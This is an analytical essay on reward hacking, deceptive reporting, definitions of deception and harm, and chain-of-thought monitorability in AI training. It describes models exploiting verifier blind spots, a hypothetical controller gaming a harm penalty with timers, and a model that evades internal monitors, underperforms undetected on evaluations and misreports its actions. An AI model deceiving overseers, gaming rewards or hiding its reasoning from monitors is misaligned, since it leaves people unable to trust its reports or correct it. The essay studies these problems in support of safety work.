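In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong raises a puzzle about the direction of the error between a proxy and the true goal. Suppose a proxy U agrees with the true goal V in ordinary circumstances, but V falls when somebody pushes U hard. Another goal, V′ = 2U − V, also agrees with U in ordinary circumstances. But if U rises from 10 to 20 while V falls from 10 to 5, V′ rises from 10 to 35. For someone whose true goal was V′, optimizing the proxy would turn out far better than expected.

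We can't tell whether people's goals are like V or like V′ just from knowing that a proxy is imperfect. In an example from Armstrong's earlier post *All I know is Goodhart*, V is the number of nails a factory makes and the proxy U is the number of pieces of metal. V′ is then twice the number of pieces of metal minus the number of nails, which nobody would want. Armstrong argues that when we reject V′, we use knowledge about human values that the proxy doesn't contain.

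Some reverse cases are less contrived. Suppose someone wants to raise average welfare and uses the welfare of the worst-off person as a proxy. If the worst-off person's welfare rises without limit, the average must too, and may well rise faster.

Several readers replied to Armstrong that bad divergence needs no special explanation. One version of the reply is that a powerful optimizer moves far from ordinary circumstances, and a correlation between two quantities in ordinary circumstances is no reason to expect one elsewhere. V′ avoids this divergence only because its definition includes U. Another reader compared the problem to target shooting. A marksman who aims an inch to the right loses a point or so, and he can't claim a bullseye by drawing the target after the shot. Disaster comes from forgetting a whole dimension, such as how far the bullet should travel.

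These replies explain why the true value would stop rising with the score, but not why it would fall below where it started. If the link between the two merely breaks, the true value would probably drift back to its usual level, which in the utility's case means reports about as informative as the base policy's. For the true value to fall below that level, something has to push it down, and in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, competition for limited resources does this.

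Diminishing returns also matter. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong considers a robot that is rewarded for each turn it spends in one of two squares, but doesn't know whether it is the left or the right one. If every turn is worth the same and left is more likely, the robot does best by going left and staying there. This is the right choice given what the robot knows, even though it looks like a typical Goodhart failure. If each further turn in a square were worth less than the last, dividing its time between the two could be better. Armstrong concludes that people fear such extreme behaviour because they implicitly know something about the reward that they failed to include.

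Honest reporting seems to have strongly diminishing returns. The first sentence about the missing backup pump is very useful to the manager, while a tenth detail about the main pump adds almost nothing. So if the backup competes with material that earns reward, the utility has reason to expect the ordinary Goodhart problem rather than the reverse one. The reverse could still happen if a model had to prepare the manager for questions it couldn't predict. The easiest approach might then be to describe the whole station, and she would learn more than anyone asked about. The utility's fixed list of questions makes that less likely.

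### Does the model search for high scores?

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, raised a different objection in 2022. He argued that a score has to withstand every possible trick only if the AI system is looking for whatever scores highest. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, or about working hard itself. In the first case, the boy has a reason to look for plans that would fool her, and her judgment has to be right about every plan he can think of. In the second case, he has no such reason, because a plan that only looked like hard work would not give him what he wants. If he expects his friends' talk about a video game to distract him in mathematics,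 he walks away from them because he wants to learn.

Turner also thinks that such values needn't be perfect. One pupil may care slightly more about grades and another slightly more about learning, and both will probably do well. A person considering three possible projects may misjudge one because of a bad mood, but they would make a much larger error if they searched every conceivable project for the one that looked best to them. An agent that thinks about its own thinking can also predict that such a search would go badly and avoid it.

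In the utility example, this means a model that cared about informing the manager wouldn't look for reports that pass the tests and mislead her. It could produce one by mistake, but it wouldn't try to produce more. Turner doesn't have the same confidence in graders. He was about 95 percent sure that developers will not train a grader that holds up against systems as intelligent as the one it grades, so he wants them to stop building systems that aim for a high grade.

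Turner separates a trained model's aims from the scores that training uses to shape it. Critics replied that the problem returns when training shapes those aims. A mother trying to instil values in her son might get a boy who values difficult work for its own sake, enrols in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, a developer who wants a system that makes diamonds might accidentally reward it for a picture of one, and the system would then pursue pictures of diamonds with all its ability. Turner can answer that a slightly wrong value is far less dangerous than a search for errors, but this leaves open how wrong the value will be.

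The AI safety organisation Redwood Research has published a more general form of this reply. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, we should expect AI systems to have patterns of thought that cause them to behave in ways that get those patterns selected. To estimate how strongly training favours a pattern, one works out what the pattern would make the system do and how much those actions would increase the pattern's influence on the deployed model. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, lists several very different motivations that fit this model. One system may want reward itself, another may want reward as a way to gain power later, and a third may have a collection of habits that happen to score well. All three can behave the same way during training, so good scores don't reveal which motivation a system has.

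A model that cares about honesty can also behave this way, as long as honest reports earn the most reward. If managers give better ratings to reports that omit expensive repairs, honest reports earn less, and each update will favour something other than honesty. Turner's argument gives a reason to think that an honest model wouldn't search for such omissions, but the original accident didn't involve a search. Even a sincere model may leave out the backup pump once in 10,000 reports, and training can reinforce that report if it earns more than a candid one.

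### What would have to be measured

Some people who accept the argument about deep deceptiveness still think its practical importance is a matter of degree. One of them considers it clearly true in the limit that a system will deceive people if deception serves its goal and nothing prevents the system from finding a way. In practice, he writes, the risk depends on how powerful the system is, how strongly its surroundings reward deception, and how many complicated ways of influencing events are open to it. He sees a large difference between asking a system to write code, where it might insert a hidden flaw, and asking it to explain why a recipe for a protein is safe. He doesn't treat Ofria's organisms as strong evidence about realistic systems, because the conditions are so different. He is unsure how likely such cases are to arise, but he thinks selecting against one kind of deception makes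 others more likely.

The sceptics' case would gain most from evidence that misleading reports receive no more reward in training than candid ones, since training would then not favour the misleading ones. The utility could test this by comparing the rewards for pairs of reports written from the same records, one candid and one misleading, that both pass the tests. The case would also be stronger if the errors in the score had thin tails, since *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggests that very high scores would then still reflect a good deal of real value.

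At several points during training, the utility should also measure how often passing reports mislead the manager. Auditors would have to look for omissions that the tests don't cover, and their verdicts must never affect the training score or the choice of model. Before training, about one passing report in 2,001 misleads her. If that share stayed level or fell as the model moved away from its base policy, that would be direct evidence for the sceptics' view. The audit would have to be large, because finding no misleading report among 100 would be weak evidence, while finding none in a random sample of 6,000 would show with about 95 percent confidence that the rate was below one in 2,000.

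Neth's example also needs a comparison with the base policy. The auditors could test how well the manager understands the station, including things no question covers, before and after training. If that understanding improved, it would be a reason to train on the tests, even if a better specification would have improved it more. For lie detectors, the equivalent evidence is how often training against one produces honest answers rather than undetected lies.

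Researchers would need to repeat all of these measurements with more capable models and with reports that the manager can't easily check, because proponents of the general argument expect accidents to become more common under those conditions. A rate that stayed flat as models improved would support the sceptics much better than a low rate in a single model.

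## The case for adding conditions to the definition

If the utility found that training was making misleading reports more common, its engineers would probably keep the tests and add a question about backup pumps. Many philosophers and computer scientists respond to counterexamples to their definitions in the same way. They think a coincidence shows that a definition lacks a condition, and that adding the right condition will exclude the coincidence. Some epistemologists answered Gettier by requiring that, for a belief to count as knowledge, the fact must cause the belief. This condition excludes Smith's belief, because Brown's being in Barcelona did not influence it.

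A new condition can concern causes, what would have happened otherwise, or the system's internal state. People have tried all three kinds in definitions of deception and harm, and each addition has excluded some coincidences but not others.

### Rival definitions of deception

Ward and colleagues' definition relies on intention, so it excludes the umpire who sincerely calls a ball in when it was out. However, it includes the case of Michael and the parcel, where Gertrude's false belief about the bridge comes from an old map and Michael merely takes advantage of it.

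*AI Deception* (2025), a survey by a large team led from Peking University, drops intention and relies on causes and effects. A signaller sends a signal, and the receiver forms a belief on receiving it and then acts. The signal is deceptive if these conditions hold:

1. The action benefits the signaller, or could do so.
2. The action is a rational response to the receiver's belief.
3. The belief differs from the signaller's own.

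This excludes the parcel case, because Gertrude held her belief before Michael offered her any money. But the formal definition doesn't require the belief to be false. Suppose the model represents the main pump as sound, and a clumsy sentence in its report convinces the manager that the pump is failing. It really is failing, so she orders a repair and gives the report a high rating. All the conditions hold, although the report has left her better informed. One could add falsity as a condition, since the survey elsewhere describes deception as inducing false beliefs.

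The survey proposes further tests for false information to exclude errors that happen to pay off, such as an invented citation that impresses a user. The signal must become more likely as it becomes more useful to the signaller, recur in similar contexts, strengthen over time, and measurably change what the receiver believes and does. A single report that omits the backup pump would fail these tests, but the omission could pass them if training rewarded it until it became a habit. The tests are a sensible way to tell an accident from an exploit, but they require a pattern of behaviour, so a developer can't use them to score one report.

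Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, adds internal conditions instead. To avoid the dispute over whether AI systems have beliefs, he defines "g-beliefs" and "g-desires" by what they do. Together they cause behaviour that tends to bring about what the system g-desires if what it g-believes is true, and different combinations must produce different behaviour. Even a thermostat has them, though only about temperature. On his definition, a system strategically deceives someone if:

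1. its behaviour causes her to believe something false, or keeps her from believing the truth;
2. it g-believes that the proposition is false;
3. the behaviour results from a g-desire that she believe the proposition (or not believe the truth) and a g-belief that the behaviour will achieve this.

Thormann tests this on a model that has picked up from internet forums the false belief that there is a seahorse emoji. The model tells a user that the emoji exists and links to a forum post as proof. The definition excludes this error because the model g-believes what it tells the user.

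A failed attempt can still meet the definition's conditions by luck. Suppose a model g-desires that the manager believe the backup pump is still in place, and it adds a sentence saying so to a report. She skips the sentence, but an old photograph on the report's cover shows the pump and convinces her. The conditions hold because sending the report caused her false belief and the model sent it for that purpose, even though the added sentence had no effect and the photograph misled her by accident.

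The utility would have little objection to counting that as deception, but it has more reason to worry about what the definition leaves out. Thormann notes that a model may flatter users only because contradicting them brings bad ratings, without any g-desire about what they believe, and he doesn't count this as strategic deception. A trained habit of leaving out the backup pump could be excluded for the same reason. He accepts this because he wants to identify systems that can adapt a deception to the listener, which he considers more dangerous. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, whom he quotes, replies in effect that a system able to talk its operators into connecting it to other computers is dangerous whatever goes on inside it. Thormann agrees, but he thinks his definition identifies that ability with fewer false alarms.

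### Harm that was coming anyway

Definitions of harm usually start from the counterfactual idea that an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turned this idea into a quantity that a training program could use. The paper considers a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild treatment cures 60 percent and has no effect on the rest, while a drastic one cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Either way, 80 percent survive, so a system that maximizes survival has no reason to prefer either treatment. But of every ten patients who take the drastic treatment, it kills one who would have recovered without it, while the mild treatment kills nobody.

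To capture this, they compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment. If U is the person's utility, the harm is the expected value of

max(0, U under the default − U actually obtained).

The system then maximizes U − λh, where h is the harm and λ sets how strongly it avoids harm. If survival is worth 1 and λ is 1, the mild treatment scores 0.8 on average and the drastic one 0.7.

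The definition correctly implies that a doctor does no harm when a patient dies after the mild treatment, because the disease would have killed the patient anyway. But by the same reasoning, if Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them, the definition wrongly implies that Alice did not harm Bob, because he would have lost the clubs anyway.

Richens and colleagues fix this by restricting the comparison to certain causal paths. They ask what would have happened if Alice had not robbed Bob and Eve had still behaved as she actually did. Eve didn't rob him, so he would have kept his clubs, and by this test Alice harmed him. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a general definition of causation that also allows some facts to be held fixed. In their example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before he is hit by a cannonball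 that would have killed him. They hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him and remove the heart attack. Batman then lives, so the heart attack caused his death. They count an event as harm only if the outcome also falls below a default level of utility.

Both repairs can miss harms. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. Beckers and colleagues point out that this is not harm under Richens and colleagues' definition if following the guidelines is the default action. It is harm under their own definition, which uses a default level of utility as the baseline instead of a default action. But that level can also be set wrongly. Someone who steals half of a lottery jackpot has surely harmed the winner, yet the theft does not count as harm if the default is the winner's ordinary wealth. Richens and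 colleagues use the lottery example against definitions that require an intrinsically bad outcome, and they note that a default utility works similarly, though Beckers and colleagues let the default vary from case to case.

The causal structure alone also cannot settle which comparison to make. Richens and colleagues describe a thief who steals $1 from Bob before a better thief can steal $2, and a woman who shoots Bob to spare him death by torture. The two stories have the same causal model, but Richens and colleagues count only the theft as harmful, because they hold the second thief's behaviour fixed and let the torturer's vary. Beckers and colleagues handle such cases with a stricter category of harm, which excludes an action if the alternative would have been worse. In their example, an autonomous car swerves into a safety fence and injures its driver to avoid a more serious crash. Swerving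 is harm, but whether it is strict harm depends on which options the engineers put in the model. It is not strict harm if the car could only swerve or do nothing, but it is if the car could also have alerted the driver and he could have escaped unhurt.

Lawyers can argue over these choices in a single lawsuit, but in training the choices become part of what the system is optimized for. An AI system that controls the water utility's valves might, for example, gain 3 points for the electricity saved by shutting off a district at noon, and lose 10 points for counterfactual harm if the district would otherwise have had water. An ordinary shut-off then scores −7. But on a day when a contractor is about to close the valve anyway, the system scores 3 by closing it first, because the district would have lost its water regardless. The system might first do this by accident, and training would reinforce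 it.

The system could then learn to create the excuse itself by setting a timer every morning that closes the valve just after noon. When the system shuts off the water at noon, the definition counts no harm because the timer would have done it anyway. Setting the timer also counts as harmless, because the system was going to shut off the water regardless. The district therefore goes without water every day, and the system receives no penalty. Holding the timer's actual effect fixed restores the penalty, as does comparing the whole policy with a default policy, which Richens and colleagues also allow.

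The repair creates another way to exploit the definition if the utility permits shut-offs that prevent something worse, such as contaminated water reaching homes. If the default action is to do nothing, a system that never flushes the pipes causes no harm by definition. The contamination that builds up then gives it more occasions when shut-offs are permitted.

### The same conditions as a reward and as a penalty

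Adding conditions has opposite effects depending on whether the developer rewards honesty or penalizes deception. Suppose a report counts as honest if it passes all three of the utility's tests (the probe, the records and the questions), and as deceptive if it fails all three. Under this definition, which is close to the philosophers' definitions, a report is deceptive if the model doesn't believe what it writes, what it writes is false, and the reader ends up with false beliefs.

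A report can pass or fail each of the three tests, which gives eight combinations. Only one earns the reward for honesty, so a model has to pass every test to get it. The penalty for deception also applies to only one combination, so a model can avoid it with any of the other seven. For example, it can fill its reports with true but misleading statements, lie only about things the questions don't cover, or come to represent the falsehood as true. Thormann mentions that a model trained to please its users could benefit from a systematically false g-belief that all their ideas are brilliant. It could then tell them so without strategically deceiving anyone.

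Suppose each definition gains a fourth test. Every report that passes all four tests also passes the original three, so the new test can't let in a misleading report that the old ones kept out. If it covers equipment removed since March, it will probably catch the missing backup pump. But if the engineers add a condition to the penalty definition, such as a sign that the model intended to mislead, any report that fails the original three tests without showing that sign now avoids the penalty. If 200 of every 10,000 reports fail all three and 120 of those show the sign, the other 80 avoid it. Four tests have sixteen possible combinations of results, and fifteen of them avoid the penalty.

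Sahbane and colleagues' shield works like the penalty, in that a policy can get past it by always leaving at least one condition of the definition unmet. This did no harm in their games, where the best remaining policy was the honest one, but a language model has many more ways to leave a condition unmet.

One remedy is to penalize any report that fails even one of the tests. But this would punish sincere mistakes like the seahorse error as well as lies, and philosophers added conditions to their definitions to protect such mistakes. A definition used to accuse someone of deception should be hard to meet. In training, however, the utility may be willing to discourage sincere errors too, although a model that loses points for every error may learn to write less.

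Even for rewards, an extra condition does not always help, because it can reject so many good reports that misleading ones make up a larger share of those that pass. If a new test rejected half of the 2,000 candid reports and passed the misleading one, that share would double. The argument also assumes that a report earns nothing unless it passes every test, but many developers give partial credit. With four equally weighted tests, a misleading report that fails only the new question earns 0.75, as does a candid report that the probe misreads.

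### Whether the conditions can ever be complete

Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, argues that adding conditions to a definition of knowledge can never complete it, as long as the conditions besides truth are closely connected with truth but don't guarantee it. Someone can then meet those conditions and still have a false belief. No feature that can be described systematically explains the error, because a philosopher could have built that feature into the conditions. The error is therefore bad luck. Her recipe cancels this bad luck with good luck, which produces a true belief that meets every condition but isn't knowledge.

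Her doctor example shows how the recipe deals with an added condition. Philosophers had proposed that a justified belief must also survive further evidence. Dr Jones diagnoses virus X in a patient who has all the symptoms and very high antibody levels. An unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies remain from an old infection, but no evidence within Dr Jones's reach counts significantly against the diagnosis. Suppose the patient has also caught virus X so recently that it has had no effect yet. The diagnosis is then true, justified and safe from contrary evidence, but only by luck. A stronger condition, that no possible evidence could undermine the belief, would exclude the case. But no false belief could meet it, so it would guarantee truth by itself.

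The argument also applies to a specification for honesty, where it is simpler because it doesn't require a second piece of luck. If the conditions don't guarantee that the manager is properly informed, some possible report meets them and misleads her. Tests for honesty face the same trade-off as conditions on evidence. According to Thormann, Tarsney defines a deceptive statement as one that tends to move a listener's beliefs further from those she would hold with all the available relevant information and enough time to think. A test that required the manager's beliefs to match those better-informed beliefs would almost guarantee the property the utility cares about, but it would be about as hard to measure as the property itself.

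The comparison fails in two ways. Zagzebski shows that a counterexample is possible, but not how often one will occur. Her counterexamples also depend on unsystematic errors, whereas training tends to reinforce systematic ones. If reports that omit removed equipment are rewarded more than candid ones, they will become common, auditors will notice what they have in common, and the engineers can write a test for it. The utility might never finish its list, but each new test could still remove the most damaging exploit. This works only if someone finds the exploits and the tests don't all share the same blind spot.

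Zagzebski lists some ways out of her problem, and two of them suit a developer better than a philosopher. One is to choose conditions that guarantee the result. The utility can do this for narrow matters, such as copying a pressure reading correctly, where a program can compare the report with the gauge. The other is to accept lucky cases as knowledge, which few philosophers want to do. A developer can accept misleading reports if they stay as rare as one in 38 years.

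### Do separate checks fail together?

Suppose each of three checks misses one misleading report in ten. If their errors are independent, all three miss one in a thousand. If they all miss the same reports, the second and third checks add nothing.

Researchers first studied this with reward models, which are trained to predict how people would rate an output. A developer can train several and combine their scores as an ensemble, in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used preferences from human annotators to test ensembles whose members differed in their original training and others whose members differed only in their final training. The ensembles reduced reward hacking, which is when a model raises its score without doing the intended task better, but several exploits survived. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), members that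 differ in their original training hold up better, but some failures still affect every member. It also describes a 2022 experiment in which Gleave and Irving found that disagreement within an ensemble was only weakly related to actual error. They suspected that this was partly because all the members came from the same language model.

A more recent experiment had a similar result with language models as judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it based on several evaluators' judgments. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the combined reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, just as it had with one evaluator. The model had apparently learned to write in ways that all the evaluators scored highly. In *Reward Hacking in the Era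 of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest that because an evaluator has to reduce a complicated judgment to a simple score, a valid proof and an invented one can score the same, and training can lead a model to exploit blind spots that evaluators share. Their hypothesis would fit the result, but they don't test it.

Rubrics are closer to the utility's list of tests. A rubric is a set of written criteria for a particular question. A language model, the verifier, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it judges to be met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. They used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in separate runs. Three frontier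 models from different companies then judged the same answers against the same rubrics, but their judgments were not used in training.

At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share, weighted by importance, of newly credited criteria that all three outside judges rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. Two larger versions of the model, trained on the medical questions with the weak verifier, showed the same rise as the small one.

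This is direct evidence that training can make a verifier's mistakes a larger part of what a model learns to do. The mistakes were common from the start, so it isn't evidence about very rare accidents. The outside judges are also language models and may be wrong. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also compares a training judge with a stronger one, notes that a fixed bias in either judge can't create or remove a gap that grows during training, so the trend is worth looking at. A mistake that all the judges share would still go unnoticed.

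Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake. In the largest group, 32.9 percent, the criterion required two things but the verifier gave credit for only one, so the reward didn't enforce the full requirement. In another 21.1 percent, the answer only touched on the right topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. Both therefore tend to fail in the same ways, but this doesn't show that they fail on the same answers, so a second verifier might still help.

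A better verifier solved only part of the problem. In the medical run with the strong verifier, judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8 percent of questions. When the same three judges compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the original model's on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

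In a sample of 500 questions, the rubrics averaged about 26 criteria each. But 90.2 percent of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and only 8.6 percent to criteria that require checking whether it is correct or free of something undesirable. After training, the model's success on the first kind rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while its success on the second kind slipped from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could mislead, so adding more criteria can repeat the same omission.

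These runs gave partial credit, so they don't test a reward that requires every condition to hold. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one model for each setting, and they describe their evidence about the rubrics' contents as correlational. They suggest changing the weights, adding criteria that target particular errors, or updating the rubrics during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a testbed for related experiments, in which researchers plant a known bias in the verifier and check whether training exploits it.

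A developer can stop training before the damage grows. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that requires no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the outside judges' scores, while the weak verifier's own scores kept rising almost to the end.

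## The case for keeping the definition out of training

One reason to trust Mahmoud and colleagues' warning sign is that it was never part of the reward. If they had rewarded the model for a shrinking gap, the gap might have shown only that the model had learned to shrink it. Some researchers apply the same reasoning to honesty tests in general. They think the utility may use its lie detector to learn about the model, but must never reward the model for passing during training.

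### What a pass is worth

The argument is about evidence. As a hypothetical example, suppose one training run in five produces a model that habitually misleads, and the utility's detector flags 90 percent of those models and 5 percent of honest ones. Out of 1,000 models, 200 mislead and 800 are honest. The detector passes 20 of the misleading models and 760 of the honest ones, so only 2.6 percent of the models that pass are misleading.

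How much a pass on the detector lowers the odds that a model misleads depends on the ratio between the pass rates of honest and misleading models. If honest models pass 95 percent of the time and misleading models pass 10 percent of the time, a pass divides those odds by 9.5. If engineers then train models against the detector until misleading ones also pass 95 percent of the time, the ratio falls to 1 and a pass no longer changes the odds.

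This is true even if training makes nothing worse. Training may even have made some of the models honest, so that fewer than one in five now misleads, but the engineers can no longer learn that from the detector. So even someone who thinks accidental cases usually stay rare has a reason to keep the detector out of training, because otherwise nobody could check whether they do.

This view has the most support in the case of monitors that read a model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes before its answer. When a model is going to cheat, its CoT often includes the plan, which gives developers evidence that may be missing from the answer. According to Gizmodo, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues helped write a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". The worry is that any pressure on the reasoning to look good could make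 it less informative. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning monitorable, according to Fortune (2026).

### What the laboratories do

OpenAI has turned this view into a recommendation. On 29 September 2026, it published guidelines for reinforcement learning that recommend giving automated graders no access to a model's step-by-step reasoning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports. A grader is a program, often another language model, whose scores feed into the reward. OpenAI's *Research and releases* page describes the document as "initial guidelines", so the document doesn't establish what graders had access to in earlier runs.

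The company still monitors the model's reasoning and activations during training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect the activations at every token the model writes and pass possible problems to automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The system adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers. As long as its output isn't used in the reward, the system monitors the model without training it.

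Companies have broken the rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed about 8 percent of the chains of thought to the reward function while training Mythos, and that the same technical error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error had exposed a smaller number during Opus 4.6's training. OpenAI found similar mistakes in its past training after it built a system to search for them.

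Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's evidence about how much damage its mistakes did. OpenAI couldn't easily distinguish the scores given by graders with access to the reasoning from those given by graders without it, and a general measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected training. The reviewer concludes that this evidence removes about 80 percent of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models.

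The reviewer's remaining concern is about rare cases. If a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1 percent of the reasoning that graders see, and they penalize only those mentions, the model could learn to stop mentioning the wish while the general measure stayed the same. He puts the chance that something like this happened at perhaps 3 percent. He can't rule it out because even a tiny share of frontier training may exceed the training in almost any published experiment on the question. The developer would very much like to keep this rare output, but training could remove it for the same reason that it could make a rare loophole common.

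### Pressure without a grader

Even if a company follows the rule perfectly and no grader ever sees any reasoning, reinforcement learning still changes the reasoning, because the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer. When an answer earns a high reward, the update usually makes the text that led to it more likely too. Redwood Research points out that researchers have seen rewards for outputs alone affect the chain of thought, and considers it very plausible that this effect matters more than the small amount of accidental grading. Companies also train new models on text from older ones, which could pass on the older models' habits.

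The clearest experiment on this comes from Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. They begin with a limit on what any monitor can gain from reading a model's reasoning. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, and Y the fact that the monitor is trying to establish, such as whether the answer exploits a loophole. The mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows the prompt. If δ is the gain in accuracy that an ideal monitor gets from reading the reasoning as well as the prompt, then

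0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)).

If the reasoning contains only 0.005 nats of information about the loophole, for example, reading it can't raise accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. This limit applies however the information was lost. Rewarding good answers can reduce the information, and so can rewarding innocent-looking reasoning.

Anwar and colleagues then trained small Qwen models, with about 7 billion parameters, on three tasks with deliberate loopholes. In a programming task, the reward depended on two visible tests, while a third, hidden test checked whether the program worked. In a mathematics task, the reward program accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. The third task was to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language, and the reward checked only whether the translation was valid Lean, not whether it meant the same thing as the original.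 Another Qwen model, the monitor, read the prompt and the reasoning and judged whether the trained model was exploiting the loophole.

When the reward depended only on the task, the monitor's accuracy still fell sharply in mathematics and Lean. Accuracy fell more in all three tasks when the model was also rewarded for satisfying the monitor. Keeping the monitor out of the reward therefore reduced the loss of accuracy but didn't prevent it. Exploitation did grow more slowly when the monitor was in the reward. In the programming task, it even declined for about 400 training steps before the model returned to the loophole and the monitor stopped detecting it.

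A developer who checked only whether the reasoning was readable would have missed how incomplete it was. A language model scored the final models' reasoning from 0 to 4, separately for how easily a person could follow it and how completely it accounted for the answer. In Lean, with the task reward alone, the reasoning scored 4.0 for readability and about 1.0 for completeness.

Anwar and colleagues made exploitation easier to find than usual by first training the programming model on a few examples of it and by putting hints in the mathematics prompts. Their experiment shows that indirect pressure can make a monitor less accurate, but not how often this happens in a large commercial training run.

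Some evidence also points the other way. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports on a March 2026 study that tested whether more than 13 models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding a particular word. Most succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. Training with automatically checked answers reduced this control by more than a factor of ten. A model that can't control its reasoning on request will presumably find it harder to hide something there deliberately. But in Anwar and colleagues' experiment, the models' reasoning became less informative even though nobody asked them to hide anything.

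The same study looked more reassuring before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations undetected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a "core goal" of its research and concludes that it also needs ways to audit models without relying on their reasoning.

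Nobody has shown that indirect pressure caused the decline. Astra is more capable, and Fortune reports that it uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. Even the critics of that design whom Fortune interviewed did not necessarily think it had made Astra harder to monitor. They were more worried that other companies would take it further.

The decline also makes a good result for Astra harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Better behaviour could explain the difference, but so could less informative reasoning. OpenAI's monitors look at actions as well as reasoning, which makes better behaviour a more plausible explanation than it would be if they looked at reasoning alone.

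### Selection by the developer

A detector kept out of the reward can still influence which model a company releases. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and that it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken. The company hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning.

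Few people would want OpenAI to release the model instead. But discarding failures is also selection, and the example of the invented detector shows when that selection matters. Suppose the utility repeats its training from scratch until a model passes. If one run in five produces a misleading model, the first model to pass has a 2.6 percent chance of being misleading, the same as before. The engineers will need about 1.3 runs on average. Discarding failures does no harm here because each run starts afresh and the detector's error rates stay the same.

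Suppose something is wrong with the training and 95 percent of runs produce a misleading model. Out of 1,000 runs, 950 models are misleading and 95 of them pass, while 50 are honest and about 48 of those pass. Two thirds of the models that pass are misleading. The engineers will need about seven runs on average to get a model that passes, and the failed runs are their best clue that something is wrong. If they report only that the final model passed, a reader who assumes the usual rate of one misleading model in five runs will put the risk that it is misleading at 2.6 percent, when it is about 67 percent.

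If the engineers keep adjusting one model until the flag disappears, the detector's original miss rate of 10 percent no longer applies, because some adjustments may only move the model's behaviour somewhere the detector doesn't work. The new rate is unknown. Further training on a base model whose first version failed is closer to this case than to a fresh attempt, although much depends on whether the engineers fix the cause of the failure or only its symptoms.

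Regulation or industry standards could increase this kind of pressure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed requiring companies to show adequate safeguards before their models exceed an agreed capability level, with monitorability as the main criterion at the first level. A company's permission to build a stronger model would then depend on its monitorability score. The company would have a good reason to keep its models' reasoning informative, but also a reason to prefer any training method that raises the score.

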